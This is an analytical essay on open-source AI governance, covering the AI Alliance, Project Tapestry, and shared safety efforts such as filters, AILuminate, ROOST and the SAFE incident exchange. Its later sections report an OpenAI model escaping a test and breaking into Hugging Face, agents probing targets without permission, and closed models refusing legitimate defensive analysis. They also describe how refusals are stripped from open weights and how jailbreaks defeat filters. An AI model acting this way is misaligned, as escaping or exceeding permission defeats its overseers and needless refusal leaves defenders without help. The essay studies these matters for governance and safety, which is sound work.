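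This explanation of Moonshot's decision is based on its market position, not on anything the company has said about its motives. Meta's decision is better documented, and its commercial position clearly shaped which model it published and on what terms. Each lab could choose differently next time, as Meta did in April, and no foundation or partner had the power to stop Meta.

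## Whether the AI Alliance fits the pattern

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 to promote open AI, though Meta decides alone whether to publish its own models. The Alliance looks like an open-source foundation because it works through two non-profits, has more than 200 member organisations and hosts shared projects. It is separate from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a cybersecurity group launched in July 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance*, 2026).

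### The launch in December 2023

The AI Alliance listed 57 founding members and collaborators. About 25 were companies, including IBM, Meta, AMD, Intel, Oracle and Sony. Most of the rest were universities, research institutes and public agencies, including CERN, NASA and Yale. The list also included the Linux Foundation.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were not among the AI Alliance's launch members. *IBM, Meta form AI Alliance with broad group of companies, universities* (a 2023 post on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World) listed four of them as absent. Weiss (2023), in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*, described the launch as an apparent attempt to challenge the dominance of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Darío Gil, then head of research at IBM, complained to Weiss that discussion of AI had focused on a very small number of institutions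 and, when asked which ones, replied, "You know who."

A group with a common opponent can still become a foundation. IBM, for example, backed Linux partly to weaken Microsoft. But the Linux Foundation and the Agentic AI Foundation include the market leaders, while the AI Alliance began without them.

The founders promised benchmarks, a catalogue of vetted safety tools, open models for science and for many languages, and software to support a wider range of AI chips. They also promised help with training and research, information for policymakers, and events. They planned to set up working groups, a governing board and a technical oversight committee. Gil said the governance was still undecided and might involve a separate non-profit. According to Futurum Group's *The Push for Open Systems*, work on standards could take years, and working groups generally move slowly compared with generative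 AI.

### How many members build open-weight models

At the launch, the Alliance said its members included the creators of Llama 2, Stable Diffusion, StarCoder and BLOOM. Those members were Meta, which made Llama 2; Stability AI, which made the image generator Stable Diffusion; and Hugging Face and ServiceNow, which led the work on StarCoder, a model that writes code. Hugging Face also coordinated BLOOM.

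Three other projects bring the number of model builders to eight. IBM publishes the Granite models, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi publishes K2, and the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich helped create Apertus. A more generous count would include companies with smaller models, such as Cerebras and Together AI.

Of these eight founders, only Meta has had general-purpose language models among the strongest available for download. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral AI and Moonshot were not founding members, and Meta now withholds its best models. IBM's main business is not language models. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes its strategy as that of an integrator rather than a builder of foundation models, and says it emphasises partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI, which were also missing from the launch.

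Calling the Alliance a group of open-weight developers is therefore an overstatement. Most founding companies sell chips, computers, software or services that people use alongside models. They gain from cheap, widely available models for the reason Riehle gives for supporting open-source complements, even if they don't train models themselves.

The Alliance has since attracted more model builders to its events. Attendees at a workshop in Paris in May 2026 included people from EleutherAI, Pleias, Zyphra, AI Singapore and the Chinese developer of the GLM models, according to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry Workshop Report*, though attending did not commit them to anything.

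### Two non-profits and their boards

In June 2025, the AI Alliance (2025) announced that it had incorporated as two organisations. A research and education charity would manage scientific and open-source projects, and a trade association would work on technology and advocacy. IBM and Meta would each supply a founding co-chair for both boards, and a steering committee from 20 member organisations would continue to guide the projects.

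The Alliance's published boards have changed a good deal since then.

| | June 2025 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | IBM and Meta (co-chairs), BrightQuery, Common Crawl, ETH Zurich, MLCommons | IBM (chair), Aitomatic, AMI Labs, BrightQuery, Common Crawl, MLCommons | Aitomatic, AMI Labs, BrightQuery, Common Crawl, MLCommons |
| Trade association | IBM and Meta (co-chairs), Aitomatic, ServiceNow | IBM | No names listed |

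In mid-August 2026, the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page listed no Meta representative on either board. Anthony Annunziata of IBM chaired the charity and was the association's only listed director. By the end of November his name was also gone, leaving the charity with no listed chair and the association with no listed directors. The Alliance gave no reason for these changes on either version of the page.

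The gaps don't show that Meta or IBM has withdrawn. The 2025 announcement mentioned only "a representative from Meta", so it isn't certain that anyone took up the seats. The AI Alliance still listed Meta as a member in July 2026. DWealth News' *AI INTELLIGENCE* (2026), a brief weekly digest, lists both Meta and IBM in an industry campaign that month to defend open models to American policymakers. IBM's staff also remain involved. Agata Ferretti, who leads the Alliance's work in Europe, is based at IBM's research laboratory in Zurich.

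The AI Alliance's website is not a reliable guide to who is active. In November its home page still carried an endorsement from Nick Clegg as Meta's president of global affairs, although he left the company in 2025. It also described Emad Mostaque as chief executive of Stability AI, a job he gave up in 2024. The list of directors was empty, probably because of an unfinished update, since an association needs directors to operate.

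Yann LeCun, a director of the charity, worked at Meta for many years but now represents AMI Labs, a start-up he co-founded after leaving. In its 2025 announcement, the Alliance called the charity a registered 501(c)(3) organisation, but the Alliance's *Blogs* page now carries a notice that the application is pending with the American tax authority.

### Who controls the projects

Whether an Alliance project has neutral governance depends on which of two categories it is in. A member keeps control of a "Supported" project and receives help with matters such as marketing and finding customers. The Alliance governs a "Core" project and keeps it in its own GitHub organisation, although the project's leaders stay in charge of the work.

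A Supported project gives rivals little protection. The member that controls it can still move later versions to a more restrictive licence, as HashiCorp did with Terraform, unless the project's current licence and contributor agreements prevent it. A Core project is closer to the foundation model because no single member controls the official repository. Its neutrality depends on who governs the Alliance.

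In August, IBM was the only firm represented among the association's named directors, so no other firm could have outvoted it. The charity did better, as its five directors in November came from five organisations, none of them a large technology company. But neutral governance is useful mainly because it reassures competitors that have something to lose, and few of the five organisations compete with each other. MLCommons runs benchmarks, Common Crawl archives web pages, and BrightQuery sells data about businesses.

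IBM went outside the AI Alliance when it wanted to share production software with competitors. In 2025 it founded llm-d with Red Hat, Google Cloud, CoreWeave and Nvidia. The software helps organisations run large language models efficiently across many machines. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation now governs the project, which reached version 1.0 in October 2026, according to IBM's *Artificial intelligence news*. Three of the five founders were not among the Alliance's founding members, so an established foundation was the obvious choice.

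This may have been the plan from the start. Zemlin said at the Alliance's launch that the Linux Foundation looked forward to helping by "providing a neutral home for essential elements of the AI ecosystem". If the Linux Foundation holds the software that rivals depend on, the Alliance is left with research, education, advocacy and whatever the existing foundations don't do.

### What the dues buy

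The trade association has four membership tiers. Every member can join working groups, publish through the Alliance, attend events and have its logo displayed. Companies with more than 100 people that want only these benefits join as silver members, and smaller companies have their own tier.

| | Gold | Platinum |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A vote for the policy committee | A seat on the policy steering committee |
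| Projects | One supported project | More than one supported project |
| Working groups | Can supply leaders | Can supply leaders |
| Publicity | Logo sponsor at all events | Named anchor sponsor |

The association's top tier works much like platinum membership of the PyTorch Foundation, but it guarantees a seat on a policy committee, whereas platinum members are guaranteed one on the foundation's board, which controls the budget. The association does not list prices with its tiers.

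The work it says the dues pay for also concerns policy. Four efforts run through 2026 and 2027: a public awareness campaign, explanatory publications, education for Congress and federal agencies, and a policy framework for AI modelled on one from the early internet. The association warns members that they can't deduct the part of their dues that goes to lobbying. In a combative appeal to companies, it says "the other side is well-organized and well-funded" and that regulation could block open-source models.

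Some of the association's money may go to technical work. The association tells members that they "fund and champion projects across the Alliance", and in August the AI Alliance said the association could raise funds for open-source projects and non-profit AI initiatives. The charity hosts most of the projects, so the association would have to pass money to the charity to fund them. The Alliance has not said how much of the dues it would use for this.

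Still, the AI Alliance differs sharply from the Linux Foundation, which spends most of its money on supporting projects. The Alliance lists policy first among the benefits it offers paying members.

### Tools, models and who uses them

The Alliance has produced a wide range of public outputs. They include tests for AI systems, small specialised models and tools for building agents.

| Output | Purpose | Main developer |
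|---|---|---|
| DoomArena | Tests whether attackers can manipulate AI agents | ServiceNow |
| EvalAssist | Helps people use one model to grade another's answers | IBM |
| Dana | A programming language for AI applications | Aitomatic |
| Llamarine | A language model for ships and navigation | Aitomatic and Furuno |

The AI Alliance's *Blog* (2026) also features GEO-Bench-2, a set of tests for models that analyse Earth observations. In September 2025 the AI Alliance joined a partnership programme of the National AI Research Resource, an American scheme that gives researchers access to computing power. More recent work includes CUBE, which is meant to save developers from adapting the same benchmark for each new system.

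It is hard to find out how much the Alliance's projects are used. The blog's summaries describe features but give no user numbers, while OpenSSF and the Agentic AI Foundation can show that Sigstore and the Model Context Protocol are widely used. Many companies' products also depend on those two tools. Low numbers would not prove that the Alliance's work was poor, since a ship's navigation model could be excellent and still have few users.

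Even the number of projects is unclear. The AI Alliance's *The week AI sovereignty became an engineering discipline* reports that Annunziata put it at more than 100 in mid-2026. Stony Brook University's *The Next Era of the AI Alliance*, an invitation to a briefing weeks later, mentions more than 30 open projects. The higher figure may include work that members do on their own.

Most of the outputs in the table came from a single member. Llamarine is a partial exception, since a start-up and a maker of marine electronics developed it together, but the two companies are partners more than rivals. The Alliance gives such projects publicity and contacts, as foundations also do. PyTorch and Kubernetes differ from these projects in that competing firms share the work.

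### Opposition to SB 1047 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to adopt safety plans, assess whether their models could cause catastrophic harm, and be able to shut down the copies they controlled. The AI Alliance published a statement opposing the bill and coordinated follow-up work, according to its *AI Policy Advocacy Working Group* page. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

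In November 2025 the trade association wrote to New York's legislative leaders to oppose the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It argued that the bill would impose impractical duties on developers, create legal uncertainty and effectively block the release of frontier open-source models in the state. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version a month later.

The objection about open models has some force. A company that sells access to a model can watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. A developer that publishes weights can do neither once others have downloaded them, so a law that makes the original developer responsible for what happens afterwards is harder on open releases. But supporters of such laws can reply that developers should be more cautious before publishing weights, since nobody can undo the release. The Alliance's members have a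 commercial interest in the objection.

The Alliance has opposed bills, and its policy working group has also commented on federal guidance about managing the misuse of powerful models and on the government's inquiry into models with published weights. Lobbying doesn't disqualify the Alliance as a foundation, since the Linux Foundation also comments on proposed rules, but it is a larger part of paid membership in the Alliance.

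### How Project Tapestry would train a shared model

Project Tapestry is the Alliance's most ambitious attempt at joint engineering. The Alliance launched it on 8 April with LeCun as chief science adviser (AI Alliance, 2026). The aim is an open model that organisations in many countries train together without handing over their data. For example, a hospital network or national archive might be willing to let a model learn from its records but unable to send them abroad.

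The plan works as a repeating cycle.

1. Every partner, or node, receives a copy of the same base model.
2. Each node trains its copy on its own data, using its own computers.
3. It sends back the changes to the model's weights and keeps the data.
4. The project reviews the changes and merges them into a new version of the base.
5. The nodes download the new version and start again.

At any point a partner can also train a separate version for its own use, which it owns and need not share.

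The simplest way to merge the changes is to average them, weighting each node by how much data it used. Suppose a parameter starts at 0.50. A large node with 90 per cent of the data raises it to 0.60, and a small node with the other 10 per cent lowers it to 0.40. The merged value is 0.58. If both nodes counted equally, their changes would cancel out and the value would stay at 0.50. Choosing the weighting is a governance decision as well as a mathematical one, because it determines how much each node's data shapes the model.

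Keeping the data local does not fully protect it, because models sometimes memorise passages from their training data, and someone with access to the merged model, or to one node's changes, might be able to extract them. Dean Wampler, who leads the Alliance's technical work, has named this as one of the hard problems, along with merging the changes and handling different hardware. A common remedy is to limit how much any one example can affect the weights and to add random noise, but stronger protection usually makes the model worse.

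### Why partners might contribute

Tapestry could restore a motive for contributing that published weights normally remove, which is to avoid repeating the same changes for every new version. If Vietnamese institutions could get their changes into the shared base, the next version should already handle Vietnamese better. Anyone could still download the base for free, but a country that had not contributed would have to add its language again for each version.

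The planners also borrowed from open-source software in designing the process. Wampler proposed keeping a history of every contribution, giving reviewers powers like those of maintainers, and allowing the project to remove one node's changes later.

Christopher Nguyen, Aitomatic's chief executive and Tapestry's chief architect, calls the guiding principle "anti-capture". He wants to prevent partners from losing access because "somebody changed their business model or their strategy". Users of Terraform and Redis had the same worry, as do organisations that depend on what Meta decides next about its weights. Governments also have recent reason to worry. At a meeting in New York in mid-2026, the Alliance's Kaushik Bhatta cited the suspension of access to Anthropic's Fable model as a reason to own AI infrastructure instead of renting it.

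At first, though, Tapestry would depend on another developer's model. Its base-model group plans to adopt an existing open-weight model and move to its own models once it has enough computing power, data and experience, according to the technical site for the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*. If the original developer stopped publishing, partners would keep their copy of the model but get no improved version from that developer.

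### What the September milestone showed

The first trials finished on 1 September 2026. BharatGen, a publicly funded Indian developer of AI models, and Monash University in Melbourne were the main partners. Four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained and tuned shared models while exchanging only weights, according to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* page.

The researchers found that halving the number of merges, with the total amount of training unchanged, made the result about a third worse. But frequent merging is awkward when the partners have unequal equipment. Suppose one site needs an hour for each round of training and another needs three. If the faster site waits, its chips are idle two-thirds of the time. If it doesn't, it completes three rounds for every one at the slower site, whose data then has less influence.

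Something like this happened in the trial. The Indian site had more computing and network capacity than the Australian one and finished processing its data first, so it merged only a couple of its partner's updates. But the system coped well with interruptions. When one site dropped out, the other kept training with the latest update it had.

A test of cultural training was less successful. Further training a model on material from a particular culture changed its answers to surveys about values but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. This matters for Tapestry because a model that reflects each partner's culture is one of the main benefits it offers for taking part. The Alliance published this failure along with its successes, which makes the rest of its account easier to believe.

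The trials showed that separate institutions could run the process, but not that it can produce a leading model. Training across continents was not new, since INTELLECT-1's contributors had done it two years earlier. The partners were also not commercial rivals. India Education Diary's *Monash joins global alliance to advance sovereign and trustworthy AI* (2026) presents Monash's part as university researchers joining a global research effort. The partners' willingness to share a model is poor evidence that OpenAI and Google, or even two competing banks, would do so.

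### What Tapestry has not yet funded or decided

The next stage, planned for September to November 2026, was to involve more nodes, work on the gap between survey answers and behaviour, and develop data rules that partners could sign. The Alliance also hoped to train a small base model from scratch by the end of the year. A frontier-scale model would follow in summer 2027 at the earliest, and only if the project had secured enough money, data and computing power.

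In its 2026 campaign, the Alliance set a target of more than $100 million for open data, models and agents, plus 10,000 GPU-years of donated computing (one GPU-year is the use of one AI chip for a year). These are targets for both non-profits together, not money or equipment that donors have promised to Tapestry. BharatGen, one of the partners, had access to nearly 14,000 GPUs, according to Analytics India Magazine, so the computing target equals less than nine months' use of those chips.

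The AI Alliance announced that BharatGen had agreed in June to anchor India's role in Tapestry and help lead the work on distributed training. But BharatGen isn't relying on Tapestry for its own model. Before the project began, BharatGen's Ganesh Ramakrishnan had said that it was not working with IBM on foundation models and was building its own Indian system that partners could add to. Tapestry lets partners keep their own models, though a partner that already has a good one has less to lose if the shared model is never built.

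Governance is also unfinished. At the launch, the AI Alliance said a board of representatives from major contributing organisations would run Tapestry. The working groups are still provisional, and one of them is responsible for turning the project's principles into rules for contributions and decisions. Organisations join through a separate letter of intent, so platinum membership of the trade association does not include a place in the project. If large contributors get most of the board seats, they could favour their own data when setting each partner's share of a merge. A fixed formula would prevent that, but it might reward partners for having more data even if the data is poor.

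### Whether the Alliance will last

It is too early to measure renewals, because the trade association was still advertising for its first paying members in July 2026. The Alliance grew from 57 organisations at its launch to more than 180 in June 2025 and 205 a year later, but many of them may pay nothing, since only the association describes its membership as fee-based. A university that lets the Alliance use its name makes a much smaller commitment than a company that pays for gold membership of the Agentic AI Foundation.

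The other measures depend on who does the work, and the Alliance has published little about that. IBM has supplied the Alliance's chairman and several of its staff, and has hosted events at its New York office. Aitomatic has provided a large share of the specialised models and tools, as well as a director of the charity and Tapestry's chief architect. If either company left, the Alliance would have to replace people as well as money. IBM's departure would probably do more damage than Aitomatic's, because IBM's name helped to attract the other members.

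### A young foundation or an advocacy coalition

The best argument for calling the Alliance a young foundation is that it is attempting something harder than its predecessors did. The Agentic AI Foundation started with three tools that companies had already built and thousands of developers were using, but a shared model has no such starting point. The Alliance has been incorporated for less than 18 months, while the Linux Foundation grew out of bodies that had been running for about seven years. Splitting the Alliance in two also lets the charity develop its projects without making every partner pay for lobbying.

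On this view, the early outputs matter less than whether the Alliance is learning to organise joint work. Tapestry, unlike a project such as Dana, has given the Alliance a task that no member can do alone and has planners who have thought about how to stop anyone from taking control.

The opposing argument is that chipmakers, universities, software vendors and IBM have different technical needs, but all benefit if governments leave open models alone. They can pursue that interest together without writing any code. If the Alliance closed, ServiceNow could keep developing DoomArena and Aitomatic could keep developing Dana, but the members would lose their joint voice on regulation, which is the main benefit the association offers.

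I find the second argument more convincing as a description of the Alliance in 2026, at least for the companies that pay dues. It explains why top-tier membership includes a seat on a policy committee, and why a group with so many technology companies has produced little software on which they all rely. It fits the charity less well, because Tapestry's partners are doing technical work together. But they are mostly public institutions and start-ups that want an alternative to the leading labs, so the charity is closer to an international research consortium than to a foundation of competing firms. That could change if companies that compete for the same customers began training the shared base and building products on it.

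## What open-weight labs could share on safety

Leading AI developers have little reason to share a model, because the model is what they sell. Safety work might be easier to share, especially for open-weight labs, which all lose control of a model once people download it.

A safety effort is joint work to reduce harm from AI. It can involve shared tools, shared information or mutual restraint, and a firm gives up something different in each case.

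| Safety effort | Examples | What a firm may give up |
|---|---|---|
| Shared tools | Filters, tests, monitoring software | Engineers' time, perhaps a selling point |
| Shared information | Reports of incidents, warnings about dangerous capabilities | Secrets and reputation |
| Mutual restraint | Limits on what to train or release | Sales |

Foundations have decades of experience with tools, some with information and almost none with restraint.

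### The case for sharing tools

A safety filter is usually a small model that reads users' requests or the main model's answers and flags anything that breaks a rule. Meta published Llama Guard in 2023, and in 2025 Alibaba published Qwen3Guard, which covers 119 languages and dialects. Mistral released Shieldstral under the Apache licence in August 2026, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. A company that hosts an open-weight model can use any of these filters with it, whoever made the model.

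The argument for sharing safety filters is that customers rarely choose a model for its filter, so a lab gives up little competitive advantage by publishing one, and doing so reveals little about how the lab trained its best model. Open-weight labs also need safeguards that other companies can run. A lab that sells access to a closed model can keep the filter on its own servers, but if a lab publishes weights without safeguards, each host has to find its own.

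### When safety sells

Anthropic has built much of its reputation on safety, and a bank could reasonably pay more for a model that leaks fewer secrets. In the five-firm example, a lost advantage of $600,000 a year was enough to make a firm keep its code private. That is 0.3 per cent of sales for a lab with $200 million in annual sales, so the lab would do better to keep its filter private if three customers in a thousand chose the lab because of it.

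Security companies sell the kind of tools they would be sharing. CrowdStrike and Okta both sell protection against misbehaving or hijacked software, and both belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group that Nvidia launched in July 2026 to share open security software. They can still publish a component and charge for the service around it, as vendors at LF Edge do. Nvidia would probably sell more chips if free safety software made companies more willing to run AI agents. Cisco has already built a tool on top of OpenShell, Nvidia's program for restricting what an agent can see and do.

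The premise therefore holds better for some tools than for others. Labs have little to lose by sharing file formats, test software or the interfaces that human reviewers use, but more to lose by sharing a carefully tuned filter that makes their model noticeably better behaved than a rival's.

### What a published filter reveals

Releasing a filter reveals little about the lab's main model, but an attacker who downloads the filter can try one wording after another until something gets past it, and nobody will notice the failed attempts.

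OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, reduces this problem by separating the model from the rules. A website operator writes a policy in ordinary language. The model reads the policy together with a user's message, reasons about whether the message breaks it, and gives a verdict. Operators all have the same model but can keep their policies private. Attackers can still study the model for general weaknesses.

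If a lab trains its model on the published questions from a safety test, the model can score well without being any safer, so whoever runs the test has to keep some questions secret. A neutral organisation is useful for this because labs wouldn't want a competitor to hold the secret questions.

### Safeguards that users can remove

Open-weight labs train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. In *Badllama 3* (2024), Volkov used a single chip to remove them from Meta's Llama 3, taking one minute for the 8-billion-parameter version and 30 minutes for the 70-billion-parameter version. A separate filter is even easier to remove, because the user can choose not to run it.

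Shared filters are valuable to honest hosts but do very little to stop the determined attackers who worry governments most. If 990 of the 1,000 companies hosting a model install the same filter, it will catch a lot of casual abuse and many accidents. But someone who wants help with a cyberattack will go to one of the other ten companies or download the weights.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering text about biological threats out of the data for 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of that text, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. They could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so filtering doesn't protect against misuse of a model with a good search engine.

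A filter for training data may be the most useful safety tool that open-weight labs could share. It is also one of the riskiest to publish, because someone could use it to collect dangerous text instead of deleting it. Labs could share it privately, but then it would not be a public output.

### ROOST's moderation tools

Technology companies have made more progress in sharing tools for an older problem, abuse on websites and apps. The non-profit Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST) started in February 2025 with $28 million in initial funding. Its founding president, Camille François, announced the launch and funding in *Launching ROOST* after the AI summit in Paris. ROOST's *Safety for Everyone* lists Discord, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, OpenAI and Roblox among its partners, along with charitable foundations such as the Knight Foundation.

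Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer* reported that partners had agreed to use the tools and contribute code back. Members of the PyTorch Foundation promise less, since they don't have to contribute any code.

ROOST began with existing software. The Institute of Global Politics' *ROOST Announces “Coop” and “Osprey”* describes how ROOST bought the start-up Cove's technology and helped Discord publish its internal tools. The results were Coop, in which human moderators review reported material, and Osprey, which helps them investigate incidents. Coop reached version 1.0 in June 2026. By the count in ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo*, three formerly proprietary products had become open source.

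ROOST has also begun working more directly with AI models. It worked with OpenAI for months on the release of gpt-oss-safeguard. In June 2026 it announced a partnership with Mila, a Montreal research institute, on open guardrails for AI, starting with the safety of young people.

ROOST supports the case for shared tools, because large competitors are paying for software that smaller ones can use for free. But child safety is unusually favourable to cooperation, because few platforms want to advertise that their rivals' users are in more danger, and an offender banned from one platform can move to another. It is also too early to tell how much abuse the tools have prevented, since counts of releases and partners don't measure that.

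### MLCommons and a common safety grade

MLCommons is a consortium best known for measuring the speed of AI chips. Its members include Google, Meta and Nvidia. In December 2024 it published AILuminate, a safety test with about 24,000 prompts in 12 categories, including violent crime, child exploitation and self-harm. MLCommons keeps half of the prompts secret. Other AI models judge the answers, and the share of unacceptable answers determines the grade.

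The grades compare each model with a reference system built from publicly available models. A model gets "Very Good" if its rate of unacceptable answers is less than half the reference's, and "Poor" if its rate is more than three times the reference's. "Excellent" requires fewer than one unacceptable answer per 1,000, regardless of the reference's rate.

In the first round, Anthropic's Claude and two open-weight models, Google's Gemma and Microsoft's Phi, got "Very Good". OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's largest Llama model got "Good". The only "Poor" went to OLMo, a research model that the Allen Institute for AI hadn't built with this kind of safety in mind.

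An open-source foundation suits a test like this well, because no competitor owns the foundation and few labs could sell a test of their own for much money. But the grade applies only to the model as its developer released it. If someone downloads Gemma and removes its refusals, the "Very Good" grade no longer applies to the modified model.

The grade is also a poor guide to how the model responds to users who try to trick it. In October 2025, MLCommons published an early test using jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Across 39 text models, scores fell by about 20 percentage points on average.

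### MOSAIC and the shortage of agreement

Companies can choose from many guides to securing AI systems, but the guides often disagree. On 21 April 2026, several organisations that write them formed Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination (MOSAIC). The Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026) lists eight charter members, including the American standards agency NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance and two projects of OWASP, a software security group.

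None of the eight is an AI lab, but the labs take part indirectly through one of them, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI). Its founders included Anthropic and OpenAI, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024). In January 2026, OASIS, the non-profit that hosts the coalition, announced a paper on securing the Model Context Protocol and named Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia among the coalition's main sponsors (OASIS, 2026).

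MOSAIC's first output was a shared taxonomy that links the terms and security controls in one guide to their equivalents in others. It was still in beta when the SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) described it. The members also planned to agree on what words such as "safety" and "risk" mean. MOSAIC's *Roadmap* set 1 August 2026 as the target for a charter and made the identity of AI agents the first shared topic, with NIST leading it. The Linux Foundation announced in *OpenSSF Welcomes New Members and Expands AI Security Resources* that OpenSSF has since joined MOSAIC.

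Common definitions take little effort to produce and threaten nobody's business. They are also easy to ignore, because every member can go on publishing whatever it likes. MOSAIC's value will depend on whether members change their own guides to match.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

In July 2026 an attacker broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Z.ai, on its own computers to examine more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI later disclosed that the intruder was one of its own models, which had escaped from a test.

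Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July and used this episode to argue that defenders need open models. In *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, the company asked regulators to treat open models and security tools as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Semafor pointed out that Washington was then debating whether to restrict such models. The group therefore combined technical work with advocacy from the start, as IBM and Meta's AI Alliance does.

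Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance grew to more than 120 members, among them Amazon and Visa, in the eight days after its launch, and a later version of Nvidia's list has 122 names. StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* named OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as the notable absentees at launch. OpenAI and Anthropic had still not joined in September, according to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*.

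Mistral, Reflection, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia are members and publish model weights. SpaceXAI has said it plans to publish the weights of its Grok models. But Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not members, and neither is Z.ai, whose model Hugging Face had used. The group includes many companies that use open-weight models or sell services around them, but only some of the labs that make the strongest ones.

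According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), a company's business model helps predict its position on open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, which probably explains why they stayed out of a group that lobbies for open ones. They don't seem to object to shared security work in general, since both helped found CoSAI and contributed to the $12.5 million in grants that Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage.

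Nvidia handed the Open Secure AI Alliance to the Linux Foundation on 2 September, about five weeks after it began, and the Linux Foundation (2026) formally announced the move on 14 September. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, had found it "a little troubling" that one company largely directed the group, and asked why Nvidia hadn't made the move in the first place. Meta took several years to give up PyTorch, but Nvidia had far less to lose because the alliance was new and owned almost nothing.

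The alliance's members have delivered many tools, mostly separately. Microsoft offers PyRIT, which automates attacks on a model to find its weaknesses, and Amazon offers Cedar, a language for writing rules about what an agent may do. Both predate the alliance. Uber published parts of a system that monitors more than 200,000 agent sessions a day, all at Uber. Nvidia's list shows that companies are willing to publish safety tools, but not that rivals maintain them together.

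Safetensors, which Hugging Face offered to the PyTorch Foundation, is a format for storing a model's weights in a file that can't run hidden code when opened. It comes closer to the usual pattern because nearly everyone who shares weights needs such a format and no lab wins customers with it.

### Reporting incidents to a common exchange

The alliance's main joint product so far is a draft proposal for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), to which companies would report accidents and attacks involving AI agents. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write it, and the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited comments on it in August.

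According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report incidents such as an agent breaking into another company's system, or continuing to probe a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. They would also report some near misses. They would have to report an incident even if the agent believed it was in a simulation, a rule that would cover several of the year's escapes from security tests.

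| Deadline | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Warn the organisations affected |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary account, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Report on repairs |

Labs have an incentive not to report their own incidents. Suppose ten labs each have one incident a year. Reporting an incident costs a lab $5 million in embarrassment and legal risk, and saves each of the other nine $1 million because they can avoid the same mistake. The reporting lab gains nothing from its own report, since it already knows what happened. If every report were public, each lab would read the others' reports and keep quiet about its own incidents.

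If only labs that report can read the reports, each of the ten labs pays $5 million and saves $9 million, so all of them have a reason to take part. A members-only exchange can therefore solve a free-rider problem that a public one can't, whereas an open-source foundation lets anyone use its code. The exchange still depends on honesty, because a lab could join, read the other nine reports and hide its own incident.

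SAFE would combine the two approaches by keeping reports confidential and publishing general recommendations. Its planners modeled it on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. American aviation regulators generally waive penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days. Axios found no such protection in SAFE, and only a government could grant it. Julien Soriano, an Nvidia security executive, told Axios there had been "very little pushback", but he was speaking about companies already in or near the alliance. Cybersecurity Dive questioned how far the scheme would spread without OpenAI and Anthropic.

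Governments can also require reports. The slides for NIST's workshop *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguish ongoing exchanges among developers, researchers and governments from formal notices to a public authority. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine cases from safety-critical industries, treats enforcement and the anonymity of reporters as separate design choices. SAFE has chosen confidentiality, but its only means of enforcement is expelling a member. The alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still lists SAFE as a request for comments.

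### Information that rivals already exchange

Technology companies share sensitive information when it concerns somebody else's wrongdoing. The Tech Coalition, a group of 60 companies, runs Lantern, which lets a platform that finds someone exploiting children pass on clues such as the person's account details. Tech Coalition's *Tech industry more than doubles child safety improvements in 2025* (2026) reports that this led to more than 350,000 actions against accounts, links and content. Lantern's success is only modest evidence that SAFE will work, because a company that reports to SAFE exposes its own failure rather than an outside offender.

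The Frontier Model Forum is a closer precedent for sharing information about AI models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. It was on the agenda of NIST's workshop in May 2026.

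The forum is a non-profit trade association, like the Linux Foundation, but it limits sensitive exchanges to a few large developers and publishes only general reports. This restriction makes sense because publishing a prompt that makes models explain how to produce a dangerous virus would help people who want to make one.

In ordinary software security, whoever finds a flaw usually keeps it secret until a fix is ready and then publishes it. This compromise works badly for open weights. A lab can correct its next model, but copies of the old one remain on other people's computers, so the finding may never become safe to publish.

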